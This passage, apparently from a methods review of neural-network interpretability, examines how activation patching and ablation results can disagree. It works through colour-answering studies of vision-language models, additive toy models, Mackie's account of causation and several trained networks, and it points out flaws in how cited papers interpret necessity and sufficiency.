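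Nooralahzadeh and colleagues take the all-position result, 60% to 84% across the nine models, as causal confirmation that the chosen layers matter. A theorem in Tanyel and Ayvaz's *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) undercuts this reading. It shows that copying every position of one layer has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole input, as long as the positions line up and each layer takes input only from the one before, because nothing from the original input can then reach the later layers. If these conditions hold here, the all-position figures only measure how often a model's answer changes from "blue" to "yellow" when it is shown a yellow banana instead of a blue one, and patching any other layer would have given the same figures. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also count it as evidence that the patches never flipped an answer towards the colour in the recoloured picture, but activations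 copied from a run on a yellow banana would not be expected to make a model start answering "blue".

The effect of patching the last token depends on the layer. At the input, the last token is the same in both runs, so patching it does nothing. After the final layer, the last position alone determines the answer, so patching it has the full effect. The test is therefore useful for finding the depth at which the effect appears. In the leg-counting experiment by Zhou and colleagues, for example, patching the last position did almost nothing in early layers but had a large effect in a late one. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that last-token patching fails in vision-language models, but they show this only for layers where the image information had mostly not yet reached the last position.

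The comparison of image and text positions is more informative. It shows that computation after the chosen layer still depends heavily on what the image positions hold. The near-zero result for text positions is weaker evidence, because when only those are patched, the image positions still hold the blue banana and later layers can read the colour from them. In Qwen2-VL-7B, patching all positions flipped 82 answers, patching only image positions flipped 57, and patching only text positions flipped none. At least 25 answers therefore changed only when both were patched, so the text positions in this model already held some colour information.

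Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, reports even weaker effects in a study of errors on yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. In 74.5% of the errors by LLaVA-1.5-7B, 91.0% of those by Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 68.5% of those by InternVL3-8B, the logit lens showed the right answer as the top choice in at least one middle layer. Zhang then patched the residual stream at middle layers, at the first token, the last visual token or the last text token, using states from questions that the model had answered correctly. At the best layer and position for each model, patching flipped the answer in 0 of 50 pairs for LLaVA, 0 of 44 for Qwen and 1 of 50 for InternVL3. Zhang concludes that the answers encoded in the middle layers do not cause the final answer.

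The choice of pairs makes that conclusion hard to accept. To keep the patch from transferring the donor's own answer, Zhang used only donors whose right answer differed from that of the question being patched. Suppose the model says "no" when the right answer is "yes". The donor's right answer must then be "no", which the model gave. The patch therefore copies a state from one run that ended in "no" into another that ended in "no", and Zhang counts it as a success only if the model switches to "yes". We would expect few switches whether or not the encoded answer affects the output, because even patching the final state, which fully determines the output, would produce "no" again.

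The one exception was head 2 in layer 20 of InternVL3, where patching the last text position flipped 13 of 50 answers. On a second sample of 50 pairs it flipped 16. Replacing the head's output with random noise of the same size flipped 7, zeros flipped 5, and patching a neighbouring head in the same layer flipped none. The head clearly affects the answer, but the difference between the effects of patching and random noise is borderline ($p = 0.056$). The donors had all answered "no" when the right answer was "yes", or the reverse, so the flips may come from removing support for the wrong answer rather than supplying the right one. The head attends almost entirely to its own position, and its output does not directly favour "yes" or "no", so its function is still unclear.

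### Interaction effects counted as one component's effect

Suppose the experimenter now patches the strawberry head in the other direction, and the logit difference in the clean run falls from 2 to 1. Noising moves it by only 1, compared with 2 for denoising. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) explain this gap for text-only models. The head's effect depends on which input the rest of the model is processing, because later layers combine the head's output non-linearly with everything that bypasses the head.

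Write $Y(a)$ and $Y(a')$ for the logit difference in the clean and corrupted runs, $Y(a', M(a))$ for the denoised run, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ for the noised run. The effect of denoising is $Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$, and the effect of noising is $Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$. Subtracting the first from the second gives the interaction:

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

For the strawberry head this is $2 + 4 - 1 - 6 = -1$. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, component A's interaction is −1 in the circuit where either component is enough and +1 in the circuit that needs both.

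Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these effects for every head in GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task. The head with the largest denoising effect, head 9 in layer 9, copies the right name to the end of the sentence. Denoising it raised the logit difference by 2.575, but noising it lowered the difference by only 0.294, which ranked twelfth among noising effects. Heads that detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. They had almost no effect under denoising because the corrupted sentences contained no repeated name, so later heads lacked the information they needed. All nine of these heads ranked in the top 26 under noising, but only one did under denoising.

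Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect "pure" and describe the noising effect as the pure effect plus the interaction. Which effect counts as pure depends on which input the experimenter calls clean. With two questions about the same strawberry, either could be the clean one, and swapping them turns denoising into noising. Each effect describes what a head does in one context, so "pure" does not mean the head's true contribution, and a ranking of heads by either effect depends on the context as well as the heads.

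How much this matters depends on the contrast. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and the last factor measures how strongly the later computation curves. Similar inputs keep the first two factors small. When a task changed a single word between singular and plural, the two rankings of heads in GPT-2 small correlated at 0.996. When the sentences differed more, the correlation was about 0.5, and it fell to 0.15 on the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 medium.

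By this formula, replacing a whole picture or adding noise to hundreds of visual tokens allows large interactions, while changing a few words of the question allows smaller ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did not test vision-language models, but Liu and colleagues found strong interactions of a related kind in all five they tested. On average, restoring every sublayer in a pathway at once had only 32% of the effect predicted by adding up the separate effects. However, a small contrast can hide components that matter. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues only swapped the names in the sentence, all four heads in one group that supports the task dropped out of the top 26 for noising.

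### Patches that work through an unused pathway

A patch can also change the answer in the expected way through a route that the model itself does not use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a small network. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which always equals $x$. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second would have an effect but is always 0, so only the third determines the output.

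Suppose an input of 1 produces hidden values $(1, 0, 1)$, an input of 5 produces $(5, 0, 5)$, and the output is twice the second value plus the third. Patching the first two values from the second input into the first gives $(5, 0, 1)$. The output stays at 1, which is correct because the input doesn't affect the output through either value. But patching only the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ within those two values gives a different result. The two inputs differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, so the patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$ and gives $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is now $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for an input of 5. This happens because the patch turns a difference in the first value, which has no effect on the output, into a change in the second, which is normally inactive.

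Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task. They trained a single direction in the hidden values of one MLP sublayer so that patching it would change which name got the higher logit. Patching this direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference on average, whereas patching all the hidden values of the same sublayer increased it by 8%. The sublayer's output matrix turns 3,072 hidden values into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on its output. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the output, the reduction in logit difference dropped to 13.5%.

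Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They helped develop the training method, distributed alignment search. They note that the learned direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a signal often comes from several components, so a component that reliably shifts half of the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

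Wu and colleagues also apply the same check to the third hidden value in the toy network, which does carry the signal. After they remove the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject a genuine pathway. They get 1.8 because they did not rescale the shortened direction to length one. With rescaling, the patch gives 5, but it also gives 5 for the misleading direction $v$, because the network has only one output and both directions shorten to the same line. We therefore can't tell from the toy network whether the check works. The GPT-2 result does not have this problem, since the output there has 768 dimensions. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also a co-author of the published version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

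Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a simpler test, which compares any learned patch with a patch of the whole state at the same place. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. In the toy network, patching $v$ raises the output by 4, patching the perpendicular direction $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ lowers it by 4, and patching both leaves it unchanged. Training that rewards larger effects tends to find such parts. In a small Qwen text model judging film reviews, a direction trained this way moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess by training the direction to match the effect of the whole input instead.

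Patching a head's whole output keeps together any parts that cancel within the head, so such cancellation is mainly a problem when patching single directions. Heads can still cancel each other. Heimersheim and Nanda describe heads that consistently push against the right answer, so restoring only the heads that support it can give a restoration score above 1. A patched run also combines one head's output from one input with everything else from another, a mixture that may never occur in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) warn in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such unnatural activations can activate hidden circuits and make a mistaken hypothesis look confirmed.

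## Necessity, sufficiency and why the two tests can disagree

Trying to break a working run by changing a component tests whether the component is necessary for a behaviour, and trying to repair a failing run tests whether it is sufficient, wherever the replacement value comes from. Researchers often sum up the two methods by saying that ablation tests necessity and patching tests sufficiency. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, states this rule. It is a good starting point, but it overlooks noising, a kind of patching that tests necessity.

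The survey defines a component as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. But the recommended test patches the component into a corrupted run, where all the other components are active too. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a model trained on protein sequences, uses a test that fits the definition better. It sets every component to zero except a chosen few, then checks whether those few still produce the behaviour. A single head in a language model would almost always fail this test, because the model needs many other parts to process the question and produce any answer.

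So for single components, the two words have weaker meanings. A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour fail, given a stated replacement value, set of inputs and measure. It is sufficient if copying its activation into a run that lacks the behaviour produces the behaviour, with the rest of the model in place.

Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the common mistake of patching some components, seeing the behaviour change, and calling those components "the" mechanism. The patch shows only that they are one way to control the behaviour. Other components might work equally well, and the model might still produce the behaviour without any particular one of them.

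### Why a strong patch can go with a weak ablation

Patching a head can switch the model's answer when removing that head does no serious damage. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that this can happen even in a simple model whose components never affect one another.

Let $s(x)$ be the logit difference on input $x$, so that the model gives one answer when $s$ is positive and the other when it is negative. In a simplified version of Khemais's model, the score is a plain sum:

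$$s(x) = c_0 + \sum_i c_i(x)$$

Here $c_i(x)$ is the amount that component $i$ adds to the score on input $x$, and $c_0$ is a constant contribution from the rest of the model. Suppose an experimenter runs the model on input B and intervenes on component $i$. The intervention replaces $c_i(B)$ with some other value $r$. Nothing else changes, so the score moves by $r - c_i(B)$. The three usual interventions differ only in $r$:

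- Patching from input A puts in $c_i(A)$, so the score moves by $c_i(A) - c_i(B)$.
- Zero ablation puts in 0, so the score moves by $-c_i(B)$.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average contribution $\mu_i$, so the score moves by $\mu_i - c_i(B)$.

The effect of a patch depends on the difference between a component's values on two inputs, while the effect of zero ablation depends on its value on one input. The size of one effect puts no limit on the size of the other. If a component adds −2 to the score on both inputs, patching it has no effect, but zeroing it raises the score by 2. If it adds 3 on input A and 0 on input B, zeroing it on B has no effect, but patching its value from A into the run on B raises the score by 3.

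Mean ablation is closer to patching than to zero ablation. If the average covers equal numbers of inputs like A and like B, $\mu_i$ lies halfway between the two values, and mean ablation moves the score half as far as the patch does. In this model, mean ablation is a weaker form of patching, so it doesn't independently check the patching result.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats ablations of language models as different doses of one treatment. Zero and mean ablation change a component by an amount that varies from prompt to prompt, and the amount under resample ablation should depend on the donor input. The choice of ablation can determine the result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that, in pretrained language models, zero ablation and resampling "disagree completely about the same neurons".

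Khemais ablates components by editing the model's weights instead of its activations, but this makes no difference for a single component. If both methods remove the same directions from the component's output, every later part of the network receives the same inputs. In five small trained networks, the scores from the two methods differed by at most 0.000008 logits.

### Three heads and one strawberry

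The strawberry example shows how much the two tests can disagree. Input B is "What color is this strawberry here?" and input A is "What color is a strawberry usually?", both with the same picture of a blue strawberry. The score is the logit for "red" minus the logit for "blue". Suppose that three heads each add −0.5 to the score on B and +1 on A, and that the rest of the model adds +0.5 on both. The score on B is $0.5 - 1.5 = -1$, so the model answers "blue". On A it is $0.5 + 3 = 3.5$, so the model answers "red". The numbers come from a construction Khemais uses in the proof.

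| Intervention | Score on B ("here") | Score on A ("usually") |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 (blue) | +3.5 (red) |
| One head patched from the other input | +0.5 (red) | +2 (red) |
| One head zero-ablated | −0.5 (blue) | +2.5 (red) |
| One head mean-ablated | −0.25 (blue) | +2.75 (red) |
| All three heads zero-ablated | +0.5 (red) | +0.5 (red) |
| All three heads mean-ablated | +1.25 (red) | +1.25 (red) |

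Patching any one head from A into B adds 1.5 to the score and changes the answer to "red". Zeroing the same head adds only 0.5, and replacing it with its mean adds 0.75, so the model still answers "blue". Judged by the flip rate, each head is sufficient to produce "red", but no head is necessary for "blue" on B or for "red" on A. The patch has a larger effect than zero ablation because both remove the head's support for "blue", but the patch also adds support for "red".

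Patching a head from B into A also moves the score by 1.5, but the answer stays "red" because the score on A starts much further from zero. Denoising and noising always move the score by the same amount in an additive model, which has none of the interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured. One can still flip the answer when the other doesn't, because the two runs start at different distances from the point where the answer changes.

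Zeroing all three heads makes the score +0.5 on both inputs, so the model answers "red" to both questions and is wrong only on B. The three heads together are necessary for the answer "blue" on B, but an experimenter who tested only "usually" questions would see no errors after removing them, because the rest of the model favours "red". Khemais proves more generally that if a set of components carries the whole difference between two such inputs, removing the set leaves the same score on both, so exactly one of the two answers is wrong.

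### Causes that are each enough

Philosophers have long studied similar puzzles outside neural networks. In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), J. L. Mackie discusses a house fire that experts blame on a short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It was not sufficient either, since the house would not have burned without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. Mackie concludes that the short-circuit was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the fire, although other sets would have been sufficient too.

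$A$ is a cause of this kind for a result $P$ if "$AX$ or $Y$" is necessary and sufficient for $P$, while neither $A$ nor $X$ is sufficient alone. $X$ stands for the other conditions that $A$ needs, and $Y$ for all the other ways to produce $P$. A successful denoising patch supports a claim of this form, where $A$ is the patched activation, $X$ is everything else in the corrupted run, and $Y$ includes the other patches that would have worked. In the table, each of the three heads could cause the change to "red" on B in this sense.

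Mackie adds that a cause explains a result only against a background, which he calls the causal field. Radiation can explain why a man exposed to it has skin cancer now when he didn't before, but not why he has it when other men with the same exposure don't. In patching, the contrasting input sets the background, so a component that adds the same amount on both inputs shows no effect.

The account has difficulty when two sufficient sets of conditions are present at once. In Mackie's example, lightning strikes a barn full of straw at the same moment as a tramp throws a burning cigarette into the same spot. The barn would still have burned if only one of these had happened. Neither is necessary in the circumstances, although it is necessary that at least one of them happen. Philosophers call such a result overdetermined. Mackie concedes that neither event meets his conditions for being a cause,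 and thinks that the ordinary meaning of "cause" doesn't clearly settle the question either.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that experiments that remove one component at a time can miss causes that act simultaneously. If two neurons each push a third close to its maximum, removing either one barely affects the third, so the experimenter concludes that neither matters. Backup heads, which take over when another head fails, are a related case that philosophers call preemption. Mueller notes that experimenters can find backups by ablating a known component and looking for new effects, but that it is unclear where to start looking for simultaneous causes.

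It is less certain how often networks contain overdetermination in the strict sense. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model. When several components support the same result, their effects often add up, so each one still makes a measurable difference. For example, ablating any one of the three strawberry heads moves the score without changing the answer, so an experimenter who measures the logit difference instead of the flip rate will detect all three. In the barn example, however, removing one cause makes no difference on any measure of whether the barn burned.

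Overdetermination also undermines the stricter test of sufficiency, in which the experimenter keeps a few components and ablates the rest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Two nodes, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Keeping only A and setting B to 0 gives the right output every time, as does keeping only B or keeping both. All three circuits get a perfect score, and preferring the smallest still leaves a tie between A alone and B alone.

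Interventions on single nodes resolve the tie. When the input is 0, forcing A to 1 changes the full network's output to 1. A circuit containing only B would still output 0, so it does not completely describe the network. Forcing A to 1 is a denoising patch, because 1 is A's value on the other input. Mueller similarly advises ablating a component where it is active and also injecting its activation where it is not. The paper that presents the two-node example describes the choice of interventions as an open problem in large networks, where two routes may duplicate each other on some inputs but not on others.

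### Trained networks in which the tests disagree

In this part, the two tests disagree in networks that learned their tasks, though none of these networks handles images. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a five-symbol string. Four solved examples in the prompt show which rule applies. They trained some of the networks mostly on copy-last examples at first, then on an even mixture.

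In these networks, Bruijns and colleagues replaced the output of the second layer's attention with its mean. Accuracy on copy-first fell to 2.06%, but accuracy on copy-last stayed at 99.1%, so the sublayer looked unnecessary for copying the last symbol. For the patching test, they relabelled the examples in copy-last prompts to follow the copy-first rule, which made the networks copy the first symbol. Restoring the keys and values of the same attention sublayer from the original run brought back copy-last in 100% of cases. The keys alone recovered 39% on average and the values alone 19%, with large differences between networks.

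Bruijns and colleagues conclude that the sublayer is sufficient but not necessary for copy-last. In their explanation, the first layer already supplies the last symbol, and the second layer's MLP can read it from the residual stream without the attention sublayer. Networks trained on an even mixture throughout seem to lack this second route. In those that learned the task, ablating the sublayer cut accuracy on both rules to about half, and restoring the keys alone recovered at least 99% on both.

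The ablation result suggests that the patch may achieve perfect recovery just by removing an override, without supplying anything that copy-last needs. Without the attention sublayer, the networks get copy-last right and copy-first wrong, as they would if they copied the last symbol by default and used the sublayer to override that default. The corrupted run is a copy-first run, so a patch that removed the override could bring back the last symbol. The three strawberry heads behave the same way, since the model answers "red" once they are gone. Mean-ablating the sublayer in the corrupted run would help to test this explanation. If that produced the last symbol as often as the patch did, the specific content of the patch would not be needed to explain the recovery.

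Khemais's own networks perform a task with a similar choice. The input is three key-value pairs followed by a marker and a key, and the network has to output the matching value. The marker shows whether the key is plain or in a fixed code that the network must decode first. In one network, patching the output of the first layer's MLP from a plain run into a coded run flipped the answer in 85% of cases, with a median restoration score of 1.043. After ablation of the directions in which the MLP's activity differs between the two kinds of run, the network still answered 57% of the coded inputs correctly. Nearly all the errors came from treating the coded key as plain, so the ablation had damaged the choice between the two readings and left the lookup intact.

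Khemais counts this MLP as sufficient but unnecessary. The case is less clear than the copying task, because the network was right at least 95% of the time before the ablation and the answer did depend on the MLP for a large minority of inputs. Khemais also attributes the result to redundancy, treating a restoration score above 1 as a sign of it, but the additive model doesn't support this. The three strawberry heads are redundant, and patching any one of them closes only a third of the gap. A single patch can score above 1 only if the combined effect of the other components is in the opposite direction. The search for sufficient components in this network also found only this MLP. A difference larger than the level would explain the result without redundancy.

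Necessity, like sufficiency, depends on the rest of the model. In another of these networks, one head was necessary for plain inputs only while the MLP in its layer was working. Ablating the head alone made 93% of the answers on plain inputs wrong, because the network decoded keys that needed no decoding. Ablating both left 99.7% of those answers right, and the errors were on coded inputs instead.

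Some of the disagreement in these examples comes from counting answers as right or wrong. That can't explain disagreement in TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts a number for one row of a table from other rows with known answers. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied the heads that compare a table's columns, three in each of the model's 18 layers. One task was to predict $a \times b + c$ from $a$, $b$ and $c$. They corrupted the input by shifting the values of $b$, then restored one head at a time.

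| Head | Largest effect of patching | Largest effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.228 (layer 13) | 0.015 (layer 13) |
| 1 | 0.196 (layer 12) | 0.016 (layer 12) |
| 2 | 0.228 (layer 6) | 0.076 (layer 0) |

The effects are in standard deviations. Patching makes the three heads look about equally important, while ablation makes head 2 look about five times as important as the other two. The rankings in the two columns are comparable, but the sizes are not directly comparable because a larger shift in $b$ would probably increase the patching effects.

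Head 2 in layer 0 and head 2 in layer 6 are different components, because each layer has its own heads, although Gupta and colleagues describe them as one head that is most necessary at layer 0 and easiest to restore at layer 6. The layer 6 head is more informative by itself, because it ties for the largest patching effect, yet its ablation effect is at most about a fifth of the effect in layer 0. In Khemais's terms, its output changes a lot when $b$ changes, but removing it harms the prediction little.

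On a second task, squaring the sum of 50 numbers, the largest effects of patching heads 1 and 2 were negative. Restoring their original activations moved the prediction further from its original value, by 25.5% of the gap for head 1 and 18.5% for head 2. Ablating head 2 again had the largest effect, but this time in layer 16. Gupta and colleagues tested only two artificial tasks, so they do not claim that the pattern is general.

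### Where real networks depart from the additive model

Khemais's theorem is exact, but real networks only partly meet its assumptions. It requires that components add their contributions to a running total, that changing one component leaves the others' contributions unchanged, and that the answer depends on a linear function of the total. Khemais also assumes that only a few directions carry the behaviour, though no proof uses this assumption.

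The assumption that the other components stay the same is the weakest. Within a layer, the MLP reads the residual vector after the attention heads have added to it, and a normalization step first rescales that vector according to its overall size. Let $r$ be the residual vector after attention, $\eta$ the term that one head added, and $g$ the normalization and the MLP together. The additive model assumes that the MLP still outputs $g(r)$ after the head is gone. In fact it outputs $g(r - \eta)$, so the model is wrong by

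$$\Delta = g(r - \eta) - g(r)$$

For a small $\eta$, this error is roughly proportional to the size of the removed term. It is zero if the experimenter ablates only the MLP, because nothing else in the layer uses the MLP's output. Later layers do use it, so ablating an early MLP can still change what they add. A patch also disturbs later components, but the disturbance is the difference between two activations.

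Khemais tested how much this matters by ablating 39 sets of components in five small networks and comparing the additive prediction with what each edited network did. The prediction was right less often when the interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83). The first 14 sets suggested a cut-off between interactions small enough to ignore and those that made the prediction wrong, but it did not hold in the other 25, and Khemais withdrew the claim. Experimenters therefore can't yet tell from the size of an interaction alone whether the additive formulas are safe to use.

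Interactions between layers can be larger than those within a layer. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), a companion paper, reports 1,440 measurements on the same networks, with a median interaction of 0.31 logits within layers and 0.59 across layers. The median total was 0.30 because the two often partly cancelled. A small total can therefore hide sizeable changes in what individual components do, including the compensating changes known as self-repair.

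The linear readout was exact in the small networks, which Khemais built without a final normalization step. Most language models have one, so removing a component changes the scale of everything that remains. Liu and colleagues found strong interactions in five vision-language models, so the additive model is a poor approximation there too. Experimenters have to run both tests on such models because they cannot work out the result of an ablation from the result of a patch, even if they know the component's values on both inputs.

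## A study in full: ablating the heads that patching found

Lietzow and colleagues used patching to identify a small share of the attention heads in five vision-language models, then zeroed those heads to test whether the models' answers depended on them. They conclude that the models answer from the picture by default, and that these heads must actively override that default for the models to answer from stored knowledge. The evidence that knowledge-based answers depend on these heads is strong, but the evidence for a visual default is weaker.

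### Five models and two questions

Lietzow and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-NeXT with 7 billion, and PaliGemma 2 with 3 and 10 billion. They took recoloured images from *Pixels Versus Priors* and dropped the radish and the spider, whose usual and altered colours overlapped, which left 467 images. They asked each model what colour the object was "here" and what colour such an object is "usually".

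The models got 86% to 96% of answers right on the "here" question, and also on the "usually" question when the object had its normal colour. When the object was recoloured, accuracy on "usually" fell to between 17.7% and 55.7%, because the models tended to report the colour in the picture.

All later measurements use only the images on which a model answered both questions correctly. Some filter like this is needed, because no head can be responsible for a choice the model doesn't make. But Qwen 3B answered both questions correctly for only 73 of the 467 images (16%), so the measurements leave out its most common behaviour, which is to answer "blue" to both questions.

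### Choosing the heads by patching

Lietzow and colleagues patched only at the last token, where the model produces its answer. They patched in both directions, from the "here" run into the "usually" run and vice versa. They based the restoration score on the logit of the usual colour minus the logit of the altered colour.

They first patched the whole residual stream, one layer at a time. In all five models, at least 80% of the restoration built up within a band of 7 to 16 layers, starting 52% to 76% of the way through the network. Patches from "here" into "usually" took effect earlier than the reverse patches. In Qwen 7B, they first flipped half of the answers at layer 18, compared with layer 21 for the reverse. In LLaVA-NeXT, they did so at layer 12, compared with layer 31.

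Lietzow and colleagues think this lag suggests that visual information enters the residual stream before stored knowledge does. However, both runs use the same picture, so the patched state need not contain the colour. It might only indicate that the question is about this particular strawberry, and later layers could then retrieve the colour from the image positions. The banana experiment by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues points to this explanation, because patching the last token had almost no effect, which suggests that the colour had not yet reached that position at a similar depth in LLaVA-NeXT.

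Lietzow and colleagues then averaged each individual head's restoration score in each direction, so that each head could be plotted as a point on a plane. They used principal component analysis to find the line along which these points vary most, and selected the heads that lay more than two standard deviations out along it. They call a head promoting if patching it moves the answer towards that of the run the patch came from, and suppressing if patching it moves the answer away.

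| Model | Accuracy on "usually", object recoloured | Usable images | Heads in the model | Promoting heads | Suppressing heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 17.7% | 73 | 576 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.7% | 212 | 784 | 21 | 8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 21.7% | 80 | 1,024 | 24 | 14 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 32.4% | 121 | 208 | 8 | 2 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 44.6% | 177 | 672 | 12 | 5 |

The selected heads make up 2.5% to 4.8% of each model's heads. This share, which Lietzow and colleagues present as a finding, is small partly because of the cut-off. In a normal distribution, 4.6% of values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, so the same rule would select a few per cent of the heads in almost any model. The near-zero restoration scores of most heads, and the large number of answers that changed when so few heads were removed, are better evidence of sparsity.

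### Removing the selected components in groups

To ablate a component, Lietzow and colleagues replaced its output with zeros at the last token only. They counted an answer as flipped only if it changed to the competing colour. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage of knowledge-based answers ("usually") that flipped, followed by the percentage of image-based answers ("here") that flipped.

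| Model | Promoting heads | Promoting MLPs | Suppressing heads | Suppressing MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 84.9 / 1.4 | 74.0 / 1.4 | 19.2 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 0.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 68.4 / 2.4 | 28.8 / 1.4 | 0.5 / 0.9 | none found |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0 / 7.5 | none found | 6.2 / 0.0 | 23.8 / 1.2 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9 / 0.8 | none found | 5.8 / 0.0 | 18.2 / 0.0 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7 / 1.7 | none found | 6.2 / 0.0 | 11.3 / 1.1 |

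Zeroing nine heads in Qwen 3B therefore changed 62 of 73 answers from the usual colour to the colour in the picture, and changed one answer in the opposite direction. No model lost more than six image-based answers. Judged by how many answers flip when the heads are zeroed, the promoting heads as a group are necessary for most knowledge-based answers in all five models.

Patching identified the suppressing heads by the same rule, but removing them had little effect. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these heads are unnecessary. The flip rate is a poor test of that, because removing a head that works against the current answer strengthens that answer rather than flipping it. The logit difference would show this change.

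Removing the suppressing MLP sublayers flips 23.8% of the knowledge-based answers in LLaVA-NeXT, which would not happen if they only opposed the answers. Khemais's distinction between a component's level and its difference across inputs could explain this. Suppose an MLP adds 2 to the score for "red" on the "usually" question and 3 on the "here" question. Patching its output from "here" into "usually" then raises "red" by 1. This works against the answer the "here" run favours, so the MLP counts as suppressing. But zeroing it on the "usually" question lowers "red" by 2, which may be enough to lose the answer.

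Only the two Qwen models had promoting MLPs, in layers 30 to 32 of the smaller model and layers 25 and 27 of the larger one. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the MLPs amplify stored knowledge once the heads have selected it. Their results show that the MLPs usually matter less than the heads, although in Qwen 3B the difference is small. The results don't establish the order of events, since removing an MLP would lose the answer whether it retrieves "red" or amplifies it. For that part of the interpretation, the researchers rely on earlier work that located stored facts in MLPs.

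### Removing one head at a time

The models differ much more when the experimenter removes a single head. The most damaging single-head ablation flipped 58.7% of knowledge-based answers in PaliGemma 3B, 41.1% in Qwen 3B, 26.2% in LLaVA-NeXT, 18.1% in PaliGemma 10B and 9.4% in Qwen 7B.

In Qwen 7B, ablating the group flipped 145 answers. For 85.5% of these, removing any one of the 21 promoting heads alone did not flip the answer. Single ablations would have shown no head in this model that mattered for more than a tenth of the answers. In PaliGemma 3B, no single head could flip the answer in 35.3% of the cases where the group did, and removing head 7 in layer 15 alone flipped 60.3% of the answers that the group flipped.

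Simple addition of the heads' effects can explain why some answers survived every single-head ablation, without other heads compensating for the lost one, as Lietzow and colleagues' term "compensated" suggests. Even where ablating one head rarely flipped an answer, it reduced the lead of the usual colour by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. Several losses of that size can add up to a flip, as in the example with three strawberry heads. Single-head ablation therefore does reveal these heads when the effect is measured by the logit difference.

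In PaliGemma 3B, some answers seem to be easier to flip than others whichever head is removed, probably because the usual colour had only a narrow lead. Removing head 3 in layer 20 alone flipped 44 answers, and removing head 7 in layer 15 alone flipped 71. Single ablations could flip only 75 of the 116 answers that the group ablation flipped, and the layer 15 head accounted for 70 of those. The layer 20 head can therefore have flipped at most five of the 116 that the layer 15 head did not, plus at most four answers that the group ablation left unchanged, so at least 35 of its 44 flips were on images that the layer 15 head also flipped. If the two heads flipped unrelated sets of images, we would expect an overlap of about 26.

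### Sufficient for which answer

Lietzow and colleagues also call the promoting heads sufficient for knowledge-based answers. As evidence, they report that patching single heads from the "here" run into the "usually" run flipped 26.9% to 74.0% of answers.

Those patches go in the wrong direction to support that claim. They overwrite a head's activity in a run that was about to produce "red", and the answer changes to "blue". This shows that the head's normal activity is necessary for "red", or that its activity from the other run is sufficient for "blue" in that setting. To test whether a head is sufficient for "red", the experimenter has to copy its activity from the "usually" run into the "here" run. When Lietzow and colleagues did this, patching a single head flipped between 0% and 2.6% of answers, so no single head came close to being sufficient for knowledge-based answers. The patches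 they cite as evidence of sufficiency are a second test of necessity, with a different replacement value from the ablations.

The heads could still be sufficient as a group. Lietzow and colleagues did not test this by patching all the promoting heads together, and the single-head results cannot settle it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that patching scores for single components need not predict the effect of patching them together.

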